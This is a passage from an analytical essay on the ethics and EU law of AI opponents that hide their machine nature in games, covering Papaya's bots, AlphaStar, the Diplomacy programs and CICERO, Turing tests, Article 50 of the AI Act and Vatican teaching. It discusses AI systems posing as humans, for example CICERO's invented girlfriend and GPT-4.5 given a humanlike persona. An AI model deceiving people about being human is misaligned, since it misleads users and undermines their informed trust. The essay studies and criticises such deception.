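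That could leave roughly $9.6 million for the players. Divided among the 11 million people in Skillz's figures, that would be less than a dollar each, though not all of them were eligible and not all eligible players would file a claim. Customers with active accounts who did not file a claim would receive credit in Papaya's games, which is poor restitution for anyone who would rather stop playing. The court planned a hearing for March 2026 to decide whether to approve these terms.

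The settlement would also end the players' right to sue. A customer who understood the terms and took the money could be said to have forgiven the rest of the debt. But the terms would bind a former customer who ignored the notice and received nothing, too. The law has good reasons to let disputes end this way. In conscience, however, it would be hard to treat an unanswered email as forgiveness, and on Villalobos's view Papaya would still owe that person money.

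Skillz itself has had trouble collecting. In October 2026 a bankruptcy court in Delaware restricted payments from Papaya's American accounts after finding that the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel before the trial, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026). Papaya has proposed to repay its creditors out of future profits, so people who still play its games would pay for its deception of earlier players. Shafir (2026) reports in Globes's *A Hen That Lays Golden Eggs* that a judge in Tel Aviv stressed that it was important to keep the business running and told Skillz, which opposes the plan, to offer a concrete alternative.

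### A bot no stronger than a person

Papaya's liquidity bots raise a harder question than its tailored ones. Suppose a bot's score is drawn at random from the scores of real people at the customer's level. The customer then has an even chance against it, and the average loss is zero. In the tournament with twenty places at $10 each, a person facing nineteen such bots has a one in twenty chance of winning $200, which is worth $10 on average. The odds would be the same against nineteen humans of equal strength. The bots might even benefit the customer, since without them there might be no tournament to enter at three in the morning.

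This case satisfies equality of chances, but the customer has made a different contract from the one Papaya described. In Bonacina's definition, each player puts something at risk. A bot has nothing to risk, so the only other party with money at stake is Papaya, which keeps the $10 if the customer loses and pays $190 of its own money if the customer wins. These amounts balance out over many tournaments, but in each one Papaya gains if the customer loses, despite having told customers that it did not profit from the outcome.

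Betting against a company at fair odds is not unjust if both sides know they are doing so. But customers who know this will want to know who sets the scores. An organiser with no stake in the result has little reason to tamper with it. Papaya had a stake and could choose its bots' scores, as it did with the tailored bots. Customers facing a liquidity bot had to trust Papaya not to use that power, and didn't know they were doing so.

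What Papaya would owe a customer for using such a bot depends on what the customer wanted. Someone who wanted only fair odds and a quick result got both, so although they were lied to, they lost nothing that restitution could return. Someone who entered to compete against other people did not get what they paid for, regardless of the odds. If they would have stayed away had they known about the bot, their consent did not cover the game at all, and they should get their lost stakes back. Groehn's surveys suggest that there are many such people, but can't establish how many because he did not ask about openly labelled bots.

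Papaya could have asked for its customers' consent by labelling the bots, publishing how it set their scores and saying that it paid the prizes itself. Cote thought that these disclosures might have led regulators to classify the company as a gambling business, and that app stores and payment companies might then have dropped it. Papaya had assured them that its games were contests of skill, without mentioning the bots.

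## Matches in which players agreed to meet an unidentified machine

Researchers can tell people in advance that some opponents may be programs and let them decide whether to take part, without revealing which opponents are programs. DeepMind did this in 2019, two and a half years after AlphaGo's anonymous games, and Meta did it in a Diplomacy tournament before it entered CICERO in the league.

### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

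In the video game StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Neither can see everything the other is doing, and a game takes about ten minutes. DeepMind wanted to compare its program AlphaStar with the people on the European ladder, which pairs players by rating.

DeepMind and the game's publisher, Blizzard, announced the AlphaStar test on 10 July 2019, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Players could opt in through a window in the game and change their choice at any time from a menu. Blizzard published the terms in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*. AlphaStar would play a small number of anonymous games, and Blizzard would not reveal when. The results would count towards players' ratings as usual, and DeepMind would use recordings of the games in its research. DeepMind wanted the games to be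 anonymous so that AlphaStar would face people's usual mix of strategies.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that AlphaStar played only people who had opted in, as most players did. Aja Huang and Demis Hassabis, who had revealed that AlphaGo was behind the Master account, co-wrote the paper. The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games and was rated above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players.

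DeepMind tested three versions of AlphaStar, which played at most 360 games in total. If more than half of the ranked players opted in, fewer than one in a hundred of those volunteers met AlphaStar, so they had good reason to assume that their opponent in any particular match was human. They had agreed to play against AlphaStar but were almost as unsuspecting as AlphaGo's first opponents.

Some players identified AlphaStar despite its anonymity. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes how they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings of the matches also showed actions that a person would find extremely difficult. DeepMind cut short its test of the second version and switched accounts regularly when it tested the final one. The players who identified AlphaStar broke no agreement,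 because they had agreed only that DeepMind would not tell them which opponent it was.

DeepMind (2019) later released recordings of all the games, so players could look for a match they remembered. If it did not also contact its opponents, they received a weaker debriefing than CICERO's opponents did. Debriefing also mattered less for AlphaStar's opponents, because they already knew they might have played a machine.

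### A Diplomacy tournament without talk

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a tournament of 200 Diplomacy games with 62 human players. Each game had six humans and one program, all anonymous. The researchers told the players that every game included an AI, but not which player it was. Players could not talk, so they could signal to each other only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's army. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and to discourage collusion they paid them by the hour instead of by results.

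Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, the researchers' own program, and their average scores were 27 and 26 percent, compared with an even share of 14.3 percent. Both did better than every human who played more than two games. The margins of error were wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

The researchers hid the programs' identities partly to stop players from ganging up on them. The seven players start out roughly equal, so a known bot would be an easy choice of first target. Diplodocus may have lost some points because some players hunted for the bot anyway, but it still had the best results.

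Some programs are easier to identify in a blind test than others. Three experts later reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. One called a version of Diplodocus "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but found another program, DORA, very unlike a person. Players looking for a bot would presumably have found DORA more easily than that version of Diplodocus.

### CICERO among players who had been warned

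Results from silent games may not carry over to a program that negotiates. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CICERO with full conversation in their 2024 study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They told players beforehand that they would face a bot, obtained everyone's consent and let players withdraw at any time. An ethics board approved the study. Players came from Diplomacy forums and were paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four humans, and copies of CICERO filled the other places.

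CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. But its copies held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if they had played only as well as the humans. Comparing results for the same starting power is fairer. CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for humans, but the averages for Italy were close, at 4.1 and 3.9. CICERO did better than the humans with all seven powers, so the warning did not stop it from playing well.

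The researchers also asked players to guess which opponents were bots and graded the guesses with an F-score, which is 1 if a player finds every bot and accuses no humans. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The researchers concluded that CICERO could no longer pass as human once people knew such programs might be playing.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the opponents were bots. In a game with three humans, a player who called all six opponents bots would score 0.8. Players could also compare several copies of CICERO. Finding the only CICERO at a table of humans, as in the original league, would probably have been harder.

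Players marked about 5 percent of their messages to CICERO as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2 percent of their messages to other humans (45 messages). They also suspected 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages and 7.1 percent of messages from humans of being lies. However, an error-prone automatic check found that CICERO broke its commitments less often than the humans did.

The study had no comparison group of unwarned players, so some of the distrust may have come from how CICERO wrote rather than from the warning. In a survey, about half of the responses disagreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs", and 14 percent agreed. The players surveyed had volunteered to play a bot and were paid for it, so some players in CICERO's original league may not have been glad to meet it either.

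### The Turing test

Unlike CICERO's opponents, who were not told they were playing a machine, players in a Turing test agree to meet one that poses as a person. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is the person.

In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, knowing throughout that one of the two was an AI. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human, rather than the real person, 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure fell to 36 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

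Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to do better in Finnish, partly because models are trained on less Finnish text. In May 2026, 36 people played against ChatGPT 5.2, each once as a judge and once as the human respondent. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which is no better than guessing. Judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

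Other versions of the test have had different results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely, using an older model, and only one participant misidentified it. In some versions, players also know less about what to expect. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people join group chats without knowing how many of the others are programs, then try to pick out the humans.

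Cameron Jones told UC San Diego that the Turing test is "a game about lying for the models". By Aquinas's definition, researchers who instruct a model to pose as a particular person in the test are closer to lying than CICERO's designers were. They intend the model to make false statements about itself, whereas nobody at Meta chose CICERO's sentence about the girlfriend.

In the researchers' defence, the judges know what game they are playing. If a respondent claims to be on the phone with a girlfriend, the judge can treat the claim as a possible trick and ask a follow-up question. This meets Austriaco's condition that both sides know the context. Clem could regard the persona as a part in a play. Skalko would be harder to persuade, because the human respondent answers sincerely and the machine succeeds only if its answers look equally sincere. But he would object to the false statements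 themselves, not to a lack of consent, since the judges have effectively agreed to hear them.

### What disclosure costs

Disclosing that a machine is playing can cause three problems. Players may target the machine, they may change how they play, and researchers can no longer test whether the machine passes as human among people who suspect nothing. Asking people to agree to a blind test in advance reduces some of these problems more than others.

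Targeting is the easiest problem to reduce, because players can't gang up on a machine until they have found it. The risk remains if the machine is easy to recognise, and the AlphaStar matches showed that players may identify a machine from its account as well as its play. But Diplodocus came out ahead in the Diplomacy tournament even with players looking for the bot.

The best-known evidence that people change how they play comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. About half played a bot and the rest played another person. Within each group, the researchers told some participants the truth about their partner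 and deceived the others.

Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. When participants believed they were playing a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

This is good evidence that people treat a partner worse when it is labelled as a bot. It is much weaker evidence against blind tests, because Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told every participant either that the partner was a human or that it was a bot. They had no group who were told only that the partner might be either. Someone told this has less reason to treat the partner badly, since the partner may well be a person.

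The penalty may also have changed since 2019. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high cooperation when 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. But they varied how often people chatted with it, not what people knew about it, so their experiment is not a replication of the earlier one.

The effect of a general warning on play should also depend on how common the machines are. Suppose programs make a certain odd move ten times as often as people do. If one of a player's six opponents in a Diplomacy game is a program, an opponent who makes that move has a 67 percent chance of being the program. On a ladder where one opponent in a thousand is a program, the same move raises the chance to only about 1 percent. Researchers can therefore keep suspicion low by spreading a few machine games over a long season, though they will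 need many more volunteers.

When players agree in advance to meet an unidentified machine, researchers can test whether it passes among people who know it may be there, but not among people who have no idea that a machine might be present. The test that remains is harder because the players are looking for the machine, and the latest Turing tests show that a program can pass it.

Concealment also limits what researchers can learn. Vinyals and colleagues note that their blind matches did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Opponents who knew when they were facing it could have studied its habits and looked for weaknesses. Researchers who want to know how strong a program is therefore have a reason to hold open matches.

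### What valid agreement requires

A machine can't ask for permission to pass as human when it meets someone, because the question would reveal that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree in advance to a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. They compare this to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen, but admit that hiding a machine may conflict with respect and dignity in a way that the screen does not.

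The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, whom Nature Middle East (2019) quotes in response, would prefer "a right to know in most situations". The two positions are compatible if each person decides individually. AlphaStar's opponents had a right to know what they were playing, and they gave it up for a limited time by pressing a button. A policy that a majority adopted would be different, because it would also bind people who had voted against it.

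Players can validly agree to meet an unidentified machine only if they are first told that one may play, in which games, and that nobody will identify it until afterwards. If the game involves conversation, they also need to know whether the machine may claim to be human, since agreeing to play a silent machine doesn't imply agreeing to play one that claims to have a girlfriend. Blizzard's notice for StarCraft covered the relevant points. webDiplomacy's general notice about AI research was not specific enough for CICERO.

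Consent to take part in a study does not always cover talking with an unidentified machine. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent and then held written conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which. They consented to this uncertainty only if they knew their partner might be an AI.

The Diplomacy tournament shows how organizers can accidentally break the terms players agreed to. Players did not know when each game would end, but the researchers had told them the chance was 20 percent in each game year from 1909 to 1912 and 40 percent in 1913. Until the researchers noticed, the contractor running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, so those players did not get the odds they had agreed to. The mistake was innocent, but deliberately using different odds would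 have been a deception that the players had not accepted.

People also need a real chance to decline. StarCraft players who ignored the opt-in button could keep playing on the same ladder without meeting AlphaStar. If Blizzard had told them to accept the machine or stop playing, their agreement would have meant less, especially if they had paid for the game or spent years building a rating. The option to withdraw matters most in a long trial, because people may forget what they agreed to months earlier.

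Finally, everyone at the table has to agree. AlphaStar had only one opponent in each match, but a bot playing France in Diplomacy affects all six other players. If five of them agree, the sixth still has a complaint, just as the father in Ulpian's example could sue although his son had consented. If 80 percent of a site's players are willing and tables fill at random, all six humans will be willing at only about 26 percent of tables (0.8⁶), so organisers should put the willing players in games of their own.

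Asking players to opt in does not involve everyone a trial might affect. AlphaStar's wins and losses changed its opponents' ratings, which slightly shifted their positions relative to people who had declined. AlphaStar played only a few hundred games among some 90,000 players, so the effect was too small to require everyone's consent. The case for asking everyone would be stronger if a machine won a championship, because it would take the title from people who may never have played it.

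### Whether volunteers are enough

Critics can object that the volunteers in such trials are not typical players. Volunteers may be more curious about AI or more confident than others, and people who dislike machines will stay away. A trial with only volunteers could therefore make a program look more successful or more welcome than it would be among players in general.

The objection that volunteers may be unrepresentative is weakest for trials that measure how strong the machine is. Ladder ratings account for each opponent's strength, so it doesn't matter much if volunteers are better than average. It would matter if they played differently from other people with the same rating, which organisers could check by comparing the two groups' recorded earlier games. In AlphaStar's case most players volunteered, which limits how unusual the volunteers could have been.

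Secret trials have unrepresentative players too. Unlike most Diplomacy players, CICERO's opponents belonged to a league for fast games. When researchers do ask for consent, the volunteers may not all take part. In the Finnish Turing test, 66 people registered but only 36 finished.

The objection that asking for consent skews the sample is much stronger when researchers study how people feel about machines or whether they would cooperate with them. Those who refuse to play may be the people who would trust a bot least, and no statistical adjustment can reliably recover what they would have done. A secret trial would include them, but only by making them play an opponent they would have refused. Researchers who think the knowledge is worth this deception need a justification other than these players' consent.

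## The EU's disclosure rule applied to an AI player

The bot disclosure laws that CICERO's developers cited in 2022 covered only commercial and political uses. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted since then, has no such limit. It requires the makers of AI systems to ensure that people know when they are interacting with one. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, after CICERO, AlphaGo and AlphaStar played their games, but a company that wanted to hide a program among European players today would have to take it into account.

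The official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page makes two exceptions. Providers need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". They also need not reveal systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, so the police might be able to send an undercover bot into an illegal online casino.

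Most of the detail comes from the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They still matter because the Commission intended them to shape how national authorities enforce the rule, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary, points out. Their only example of a game character under Article 50(1) comes from single-player games. Applying the rule to an opponent in a multiplayer game therefore requires inference, and a court could disagree.

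### Who has to tell the players

The duty to disclose falls on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. This includes an organisation that builds a system for its own use.

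Companies outside the EU are providers too if people in the EU use their system's output. The guidelines make an allowance for use that a foreign company could not foresee or did not authorise. A company that enters a bot in an open online league would struggle to argue that it could not foresee European opponents.

A court would probably not let a company avoid the rule by entering its program under a pseudonym such as "Magister". The company could argue that it never put the program into service "under its own name", but accepting that argument would exempt the companies that hid their programs best.

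Article 50(1) places its duty on the provider of an AI system, not on a business that merely uses one. If a studio buys a finished negotiating bot and adds it unchanged to its online strategy game, the bot's maker is the provider. If the studio retrains the bot on its own players' games and releases it under its own name, the studio becomes the provider of a new system. The studio is also the provider if it licenses only a language model and builds the bot itself, because the rule applies to systems and not to the models inside them. Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*, an article for the games industry, advises studios to consider this when negotiating licences, because the licence determines who is liable for labelling.

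Providers must clearly tell each person that they are interacting with an AI, no later than the first interaction. In Diplomacy, that would mean telling all six opponents before the bot sends them a message or moves a unit.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including an opponent, can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small studio with a turnover of €3 million a fine of up to €90,000.

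Programs already in use on 2 August had to comply from that day. Lawmakers gave existing systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as artificial. Both duties now apply to a bot that writes messages, as CICERO did. An invisible mark in its messages would not satisfy Article 50(1), because the other players would not see it.

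### Whether playing counts as interacting

Article 50(1) applies only to an AI system that its provider intends to interact directly with people. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers machines that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. A Go program does this when it works out a move from the position on the board.

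An AI player can interact with people without talking to them. The European Commission describes interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions in which each side can respond to the other. AlphaGo never chatted with its opponents, but it fits this description because it responded to their moves. Diplodocus, which played Diplomacy without messages, would count as interacting for the same reason, and so would AlphaStar.

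It is harder to say whether AlphaGo interacted directly with its opponents, because a human operator entered its moves. The guidelines exclude cases in which a person passes on an AI system's output, such as customer service staff who use AI to help them write to customers. But the exclusion doesn't apply just because a company gives someone the chance to intervene. Staff must properly review the output and send it as the customer's main contact. An operator who copies every move without judging it doesn't meet that test, so DeepMind probably could not have relied on the exclusion.

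If a person secretly consults a program and then chooses a move, his opponents may rightly call him a cheat, but they are still playing against a person rather than an AI. Article 50(1) therefore leaves that kind of cheating to the rules of the game.

Article 50(1) might also not have covered Papaya's bots, which cost people more money than any other hidden players discussed so far. The judge in that case found that the bots were essentially scores chosen by algorithms, and simple automated responses fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Papaya did adjust some scores to the customer, but the customer played alone and could do nothing that the bot would respond to, so it is hard to call that a two-way exchange.

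EU consumer law could fill this gap. The guidelines mention the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which forbids businesses from misleading customers about a product's main characteristics, whether through statements or omissions. The main characteristics of a paid tournament surely include whether the opponents are real people.

### When an opponent is obviously a machine

To use the exception for obvious cases, a provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people it did not have in mind, and then ask what an average member of that audience would notice. The European Commission wants authorities to read the exception narrowly, limiting it to cases where "almost no doubt" remains.

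The example from games concerns non-playable characters, which are video game characters controlled by the software. A provider need not label an AI-driven character in a single-player game if the nature of the game makes it clear that no other person can take part and if it is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones, that the character is an AI.

The reason for this exemption does not carry over to multiplayer games, where other people can take part and usually do. Some characters in online games may still not need a label. A shopkeeper who stands at the same stall all day and sells potions to thousands of players may be obviously artificial. An opponent in a practice mode called "play against the computer" is obviously artificial because of the mode's name. But a program that takes a player's seat, with the same kind of username and the same controls as everyone else, looks like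 a person. If this reasoning is right, the exception would not have covered CICERO, AlphaStar or the Master account.

A provider must inform people that they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, and an opponent can't judge a player's strength before the first move. DeepMind might have argued that Master's winning streak made it obvious, at least to professionals, that Master was an AI, but this would have come too late for the opponents whose losses made up the streak.

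The Commission does not accept that providers can stay silent on the grounds that everyone now knows bots are common online, because knowing that AI systems exist does not help a person recognise one. It also treats people's growing difficulty in telling AI systems from humans as a reason to narrow the exception. On the expectations reading of consent, players have less reason to complain about meeting a bot as bots become more common, whereas under EU law providers can stay silent less often as bots get better at passing as people.

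### What counts as telling them

The European Commission allows providers to mention AI in the terms of service, but only in addition to a notice that people see when they interact with the system. It also considers a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI" too vague on a site that offers many services.

webDiplomacy's general notice about AI research in 2022 would have failed on both counts. A player who never read the terms did not know about the bots, and one who did read them could not tell which games to avoid.

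It would be enough for the site to show the words "AI player" beside one of the seven powers, or for the bot to identify itself as an AI in its first message. Either would work in an anonymous league, because players would learn that a machine is playing France, for example, but not who built it. A profile picture of a young man would undermine the disclosure, since the Commission warns against human-like representations that mislead users.

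One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as those where users may become emotionally attached to a system or are at risk of addiction-like behaviour. It does not mention gambling among these settings, but a bot that plays for money late into the night seems to be a clear case.

The provider must also design the system to disclose what it is whenever someone asks. This is stricter than Aquinas, who would have let a human player evade the question as long as the player said nothing false. A bot that replied "interesting", as Aja Huang did when people guessed that Master was AlphaGo, would not meet the Commission's standard. Huang himself could still give that answer, because the duty covers the system's behavior, not what its developers post online.

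The player asked CICERO where it had been, not whether it was human. But the guidelines also call for disclosure when the conversation suggests that a person is likely to be misled about whether they are dealing with an AI. A reply about being on the phone with a girlfriend would mislead almost anyone about that. A provider following the guidelines would therefore have to keep its bot from inventing a private life, or at least have it correct the impression immediately.

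Once the other players know that a program controls France, Article 50(1) does not prohibit the program from bluffing, for example by promising England support and then attacking.

### Repeating CICERO's trial under the research exclusion

Meta could probably run the CICERO trial again without telling the players. Article 2(6) of the Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems built and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The guidelines give the example of researchers who build a system to test whether people can distinguish it from a human in spoken conversation. Those researchers do not have to tell people they are talking to an AI.

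The example is close to what Meta did, apart from the use of speech, and Meta called CICERO purely a research project. Article 2(6) does not distinguish between universities and companies. The exclusion most clearly protects the team's attempt to have CICERO pass as human.

The exclusion removes a legal duty under the AI Act, but it does not mean the players have consented. The Commission says the exclusion leaves research ethics and data protection law in place. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory introduction, also calls for researchers to follow recognised ethical and professional standards (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Independent review, early debriefing and the right to withdraw data would therefore matter as much in a new trial as they did in 2022.

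Many current experiments fit the exclusion less clearly than CICERO does. Meta trained CICERO for research, but the recent Turing tests used commercial models such as GPT-4.5. Under Recital 25, a system that was not developed solely for research remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it. Researchers could answer that the model, their instructions and a chat window together form a new system built only for their study. This argument is reasonable because the Act distinguishes models from systems, but it is weaker when researchers only tell an ordinary commercial chatbot to pose as a student, since they have developed almost nothing.

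Publishing the program may also bring it back under the Act. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that researchers who release a system alongside a paper, as is common in the field, could lose the exemption and become liable. Under the later guidelines, an open-source licence does not exempt a system from Article 50, and a system that reaches the market as a result of research must comply. The guidelines do not clearly settle whether posting code for other scientists to check counts as putting a system on the market. A cautious team could build a disclosure message into the public version and leave it out of the version used in the study.

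### Commercial use and tests on the public

Suppose Meta had also offered CICERO to paying subscribers as a practice opponent. Research would no longer have been its sole purpose, and the European Commission says that the disclosure duty then applies. Meta would have had to tell subscribers that they were playing an AI, but it is less clear whether it could still have hidden the same program in a research league. The phrase "sole purpose" suggests that it could not, because the Act excludes a system according to its purpose, and this system would have had two. A company that wanted to do both would be safer keeping a separate version for research.

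A studio that is still developing a commercial bot might rely instead on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. For example, the studio can let the bot play against copies of itself without disclosure. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a month of unannounced games on a public ladder would very likely count as such testing.

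The Act makes it hard for the studio to argue that its unfinished bot is not yet in service and that the studio is therefore not yet a provider. According to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a real-world test does not count as putting a system into service if it meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60, which implies that other tests can count. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, which are testing schemes under official supervision. Article 60 covers tests outside sandboxes, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, and a bot that plays board games is very unlikely to be one. Unless it joins a sandbox, the studio should therefore assume that it has to tell the public.

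DeepMind tested a new AlphaGo prototype in sixty anonymous Go games. Whether opponents in such a test have a right to know they are playing an AI can depend on which exclusion applies. If AlphaGo existed only for research, Article 2(6) would allow such a test in public. If DeepMind had been preparing a product, the same games would have been real-world testing, and the opponents would have had a right to know, even though their experience would have been the same.

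The rules for high-risk systems are stricter about consent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, people must freely agree to take part in an Article 60 test after learning about its nature and aims. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing provision* lists the Article 60 framework as in force since 2 August 2026. The AI Act therefore requires informed consent for some commercial tests but not for a purely scientific trial in which people unknowingly negotiate with a machine for hours. Lawmakers presumably left such trials to research ethics, which works only if researchers follow it.

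### Whether players can agree to a blind match

StarCraft players agreed to play against AlphaStar without being told which opponent it was. If a company ran the same matches for a commercial purpose today, that agreement might not excuse it from telling players they were facing an AI. Article 50(1) has exceptions for criminal investigations and for cases where it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, but none for people who prefer not to be told.

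The company could argue that the volunteers' agreement brings the game under the exception for obvious cases, which takes the circumstances into account. This would not have worked for AlphaStar, because volunteers met it so rarely that they had good reason to think any given opponent was human. A warning that an opponent may be an AI leaves far more doubt than the "almost no doubt" standard allows.

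Organisers have a better argument if every game includes a machine. In the Diplodocus tournament, the researchers told players that one of the seven powers was an AI but not which one. Those players knew they were interacting with an AI system, which is what Article 50(1) literally requires. The European Commission, however, describes the duty as telling people about the artificial nature of their "counterpart". In Diplomacy a player has six counterparts and deals with each separately, so this wording seems to require the organisers to say which one is the machine.

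The rule's purpose does not settle the matter either. The Commission says disclosure lets people make informed decisions and decide how far to trust what they are told. Volunteers for a blind match have made an informed decision to join, but during the game they cannot adjust their trust in a particular ally because they don't know whether that ally is the machine. This matters more in a game built on negotiation than in one where players don't communicate.

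The duty to answer questions creates a further problem for games about spotting the machine. In a commercial party game where five people and a chatbot exchange messages and the people vote on who is artificial, someone will soon ask the chatbot whether it is human. Having to answer truthfully would end the game. The players joined to be fooled, and on Austriaco's account of lying they would understand the chatbot's denial as a move in the game. The guidelines make no exception for this, but they are not binding, and a court might make one because the players would suffer none of the deception that the rule exists to prevent.

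Until a court accepts an opt-in button as a waiver, a company cannot safely treat it as one. The company can label its bots, or keep the blind match purely scientific and use the research exclusion. In the second case, the volunteers' agreement would morally justify the secrecy, though the law would not have required their agreement.

### Private individuals who run bots

Article 50(1) places a duty on the maker of an AI agent, but not on someone who lets the agent play Diplomacy on his account for fun, because he only uses the system. The European Commission expects providers to design agents that identify themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights the final text's specific wording on agents.

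An agent should also reveal on whose behalf it is acting. In an anonymous league, this would expose the account's owner and break the league's rules. The Commission does not discuss this case. An agent that said "I am an AI playing for the person who holds this seat" would tell the other players what they most need to know without naming anyone.

Running bots for regular profit counts as a professional activity, so a man who makes his living from poker bots cannot claim to be a private user. But if he bought the bots from someone else, he still has no duty under Article 50(1), because it places none on professional users either. The seller has broken the rule if it designed the bots to pass as people, and the poker site can ban the man who runs them. His opponents would need another law, such as fraud law, to hold him responsible.

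A hobbyist who writes his own bot is harder to classify. The definition of a provider includes individuals, and the exclusion for personal, non-professional activity applies only to people who use systems. On a literal reading, a student who builds a Diplomacy bot and quietly enters it in a league could be a provider with the same duty as Meta. But the Commission's example of a system built for its maker's own use concerns a company or another organisation, so the student's position is uncertain. He looks much more like a provider if he publishes the bot for others to run, even for free.

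### Children among the players

The rule protects children mainly by changing what counts as obvious. The European Commission expects the average member of an audience that includes minors to notice less than the average adult. If a game is open to the general public and children are less likely to recognize its characters as artificial, the provider cannot use the exception for obvious cases. Even a single-player game might therefore need a notice if a talkative character could convince a seven-year-old that it was a real person.

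An age rating would not necessarily solve the problem, because a provider has to consider who is reasonably likely to play, not only the intended audience. If a studio knows that many twelve-year-olds play a game it made for adults, it should plan for them.

Where children may play, the notice must be easy for them to find and understand. A small "AI" badge might be enough for an adult who plays Diplomacy by text, but a young child may not know what the letters mean. The Commission suggests pictures, videos or characters, and thinks children will probably also need reminders. A robot's face beside the opponent's name, with a spoken sentence at the start of each game, would work better for young children.

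Blind matches are also harder to justify when children play. An adult who presses an opt-in button can understand that an opponent may be a machine and that nobody will say which one until later, but a young child may press it just to start the game. Even if a court eventually allowed adults to waive disclosure, it would have good reason not to treat a child's click as the same kind of agreement.

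## The Vatican's warning against presenting AI as a person

EU law requires an AI player to be identifiable so that people can decide how far to trust it. The Catholic Church has a similar teaching but bases it mainly on human relationships. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. Paragraph 62 states that "misrepresenting AI as a person should always be avoided" and calls doing so for fraudulent purposes "a grave ethical violation". Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in 2026, first in a message on communication and then in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a papal letter with high teaching authority.

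Neither the note nor Leo's message mentions games, so applying them to a hidden AI opponent requires interpretation. Paragraph 62 can be read in two ways, which lead to different answers about blind matches.

### Two degrees of wrong

The first clause of paragraph 62 covers every case but does not specify how serious each one is. Only the clause about fraud describes the act as grave. The next sentence says that using AI to deceive people in other settings, such as education or human relationships, is also immoral. Aquinas similarly forbade all lies but counted a lie meant to injure someone as a mortal sin.

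The English version is a translation. In the Italian text, published in a Vatican press bulletin (2025), the first clause uses the conditional *si dovrebbe sempre evitare* ("one should always avoid"), while the second states outright that such fraud *costituisce* ("constitutes") a grave violation. Italians use the conditional for firm duties as well as for advice, and the word "always" suggests a firm duty here.

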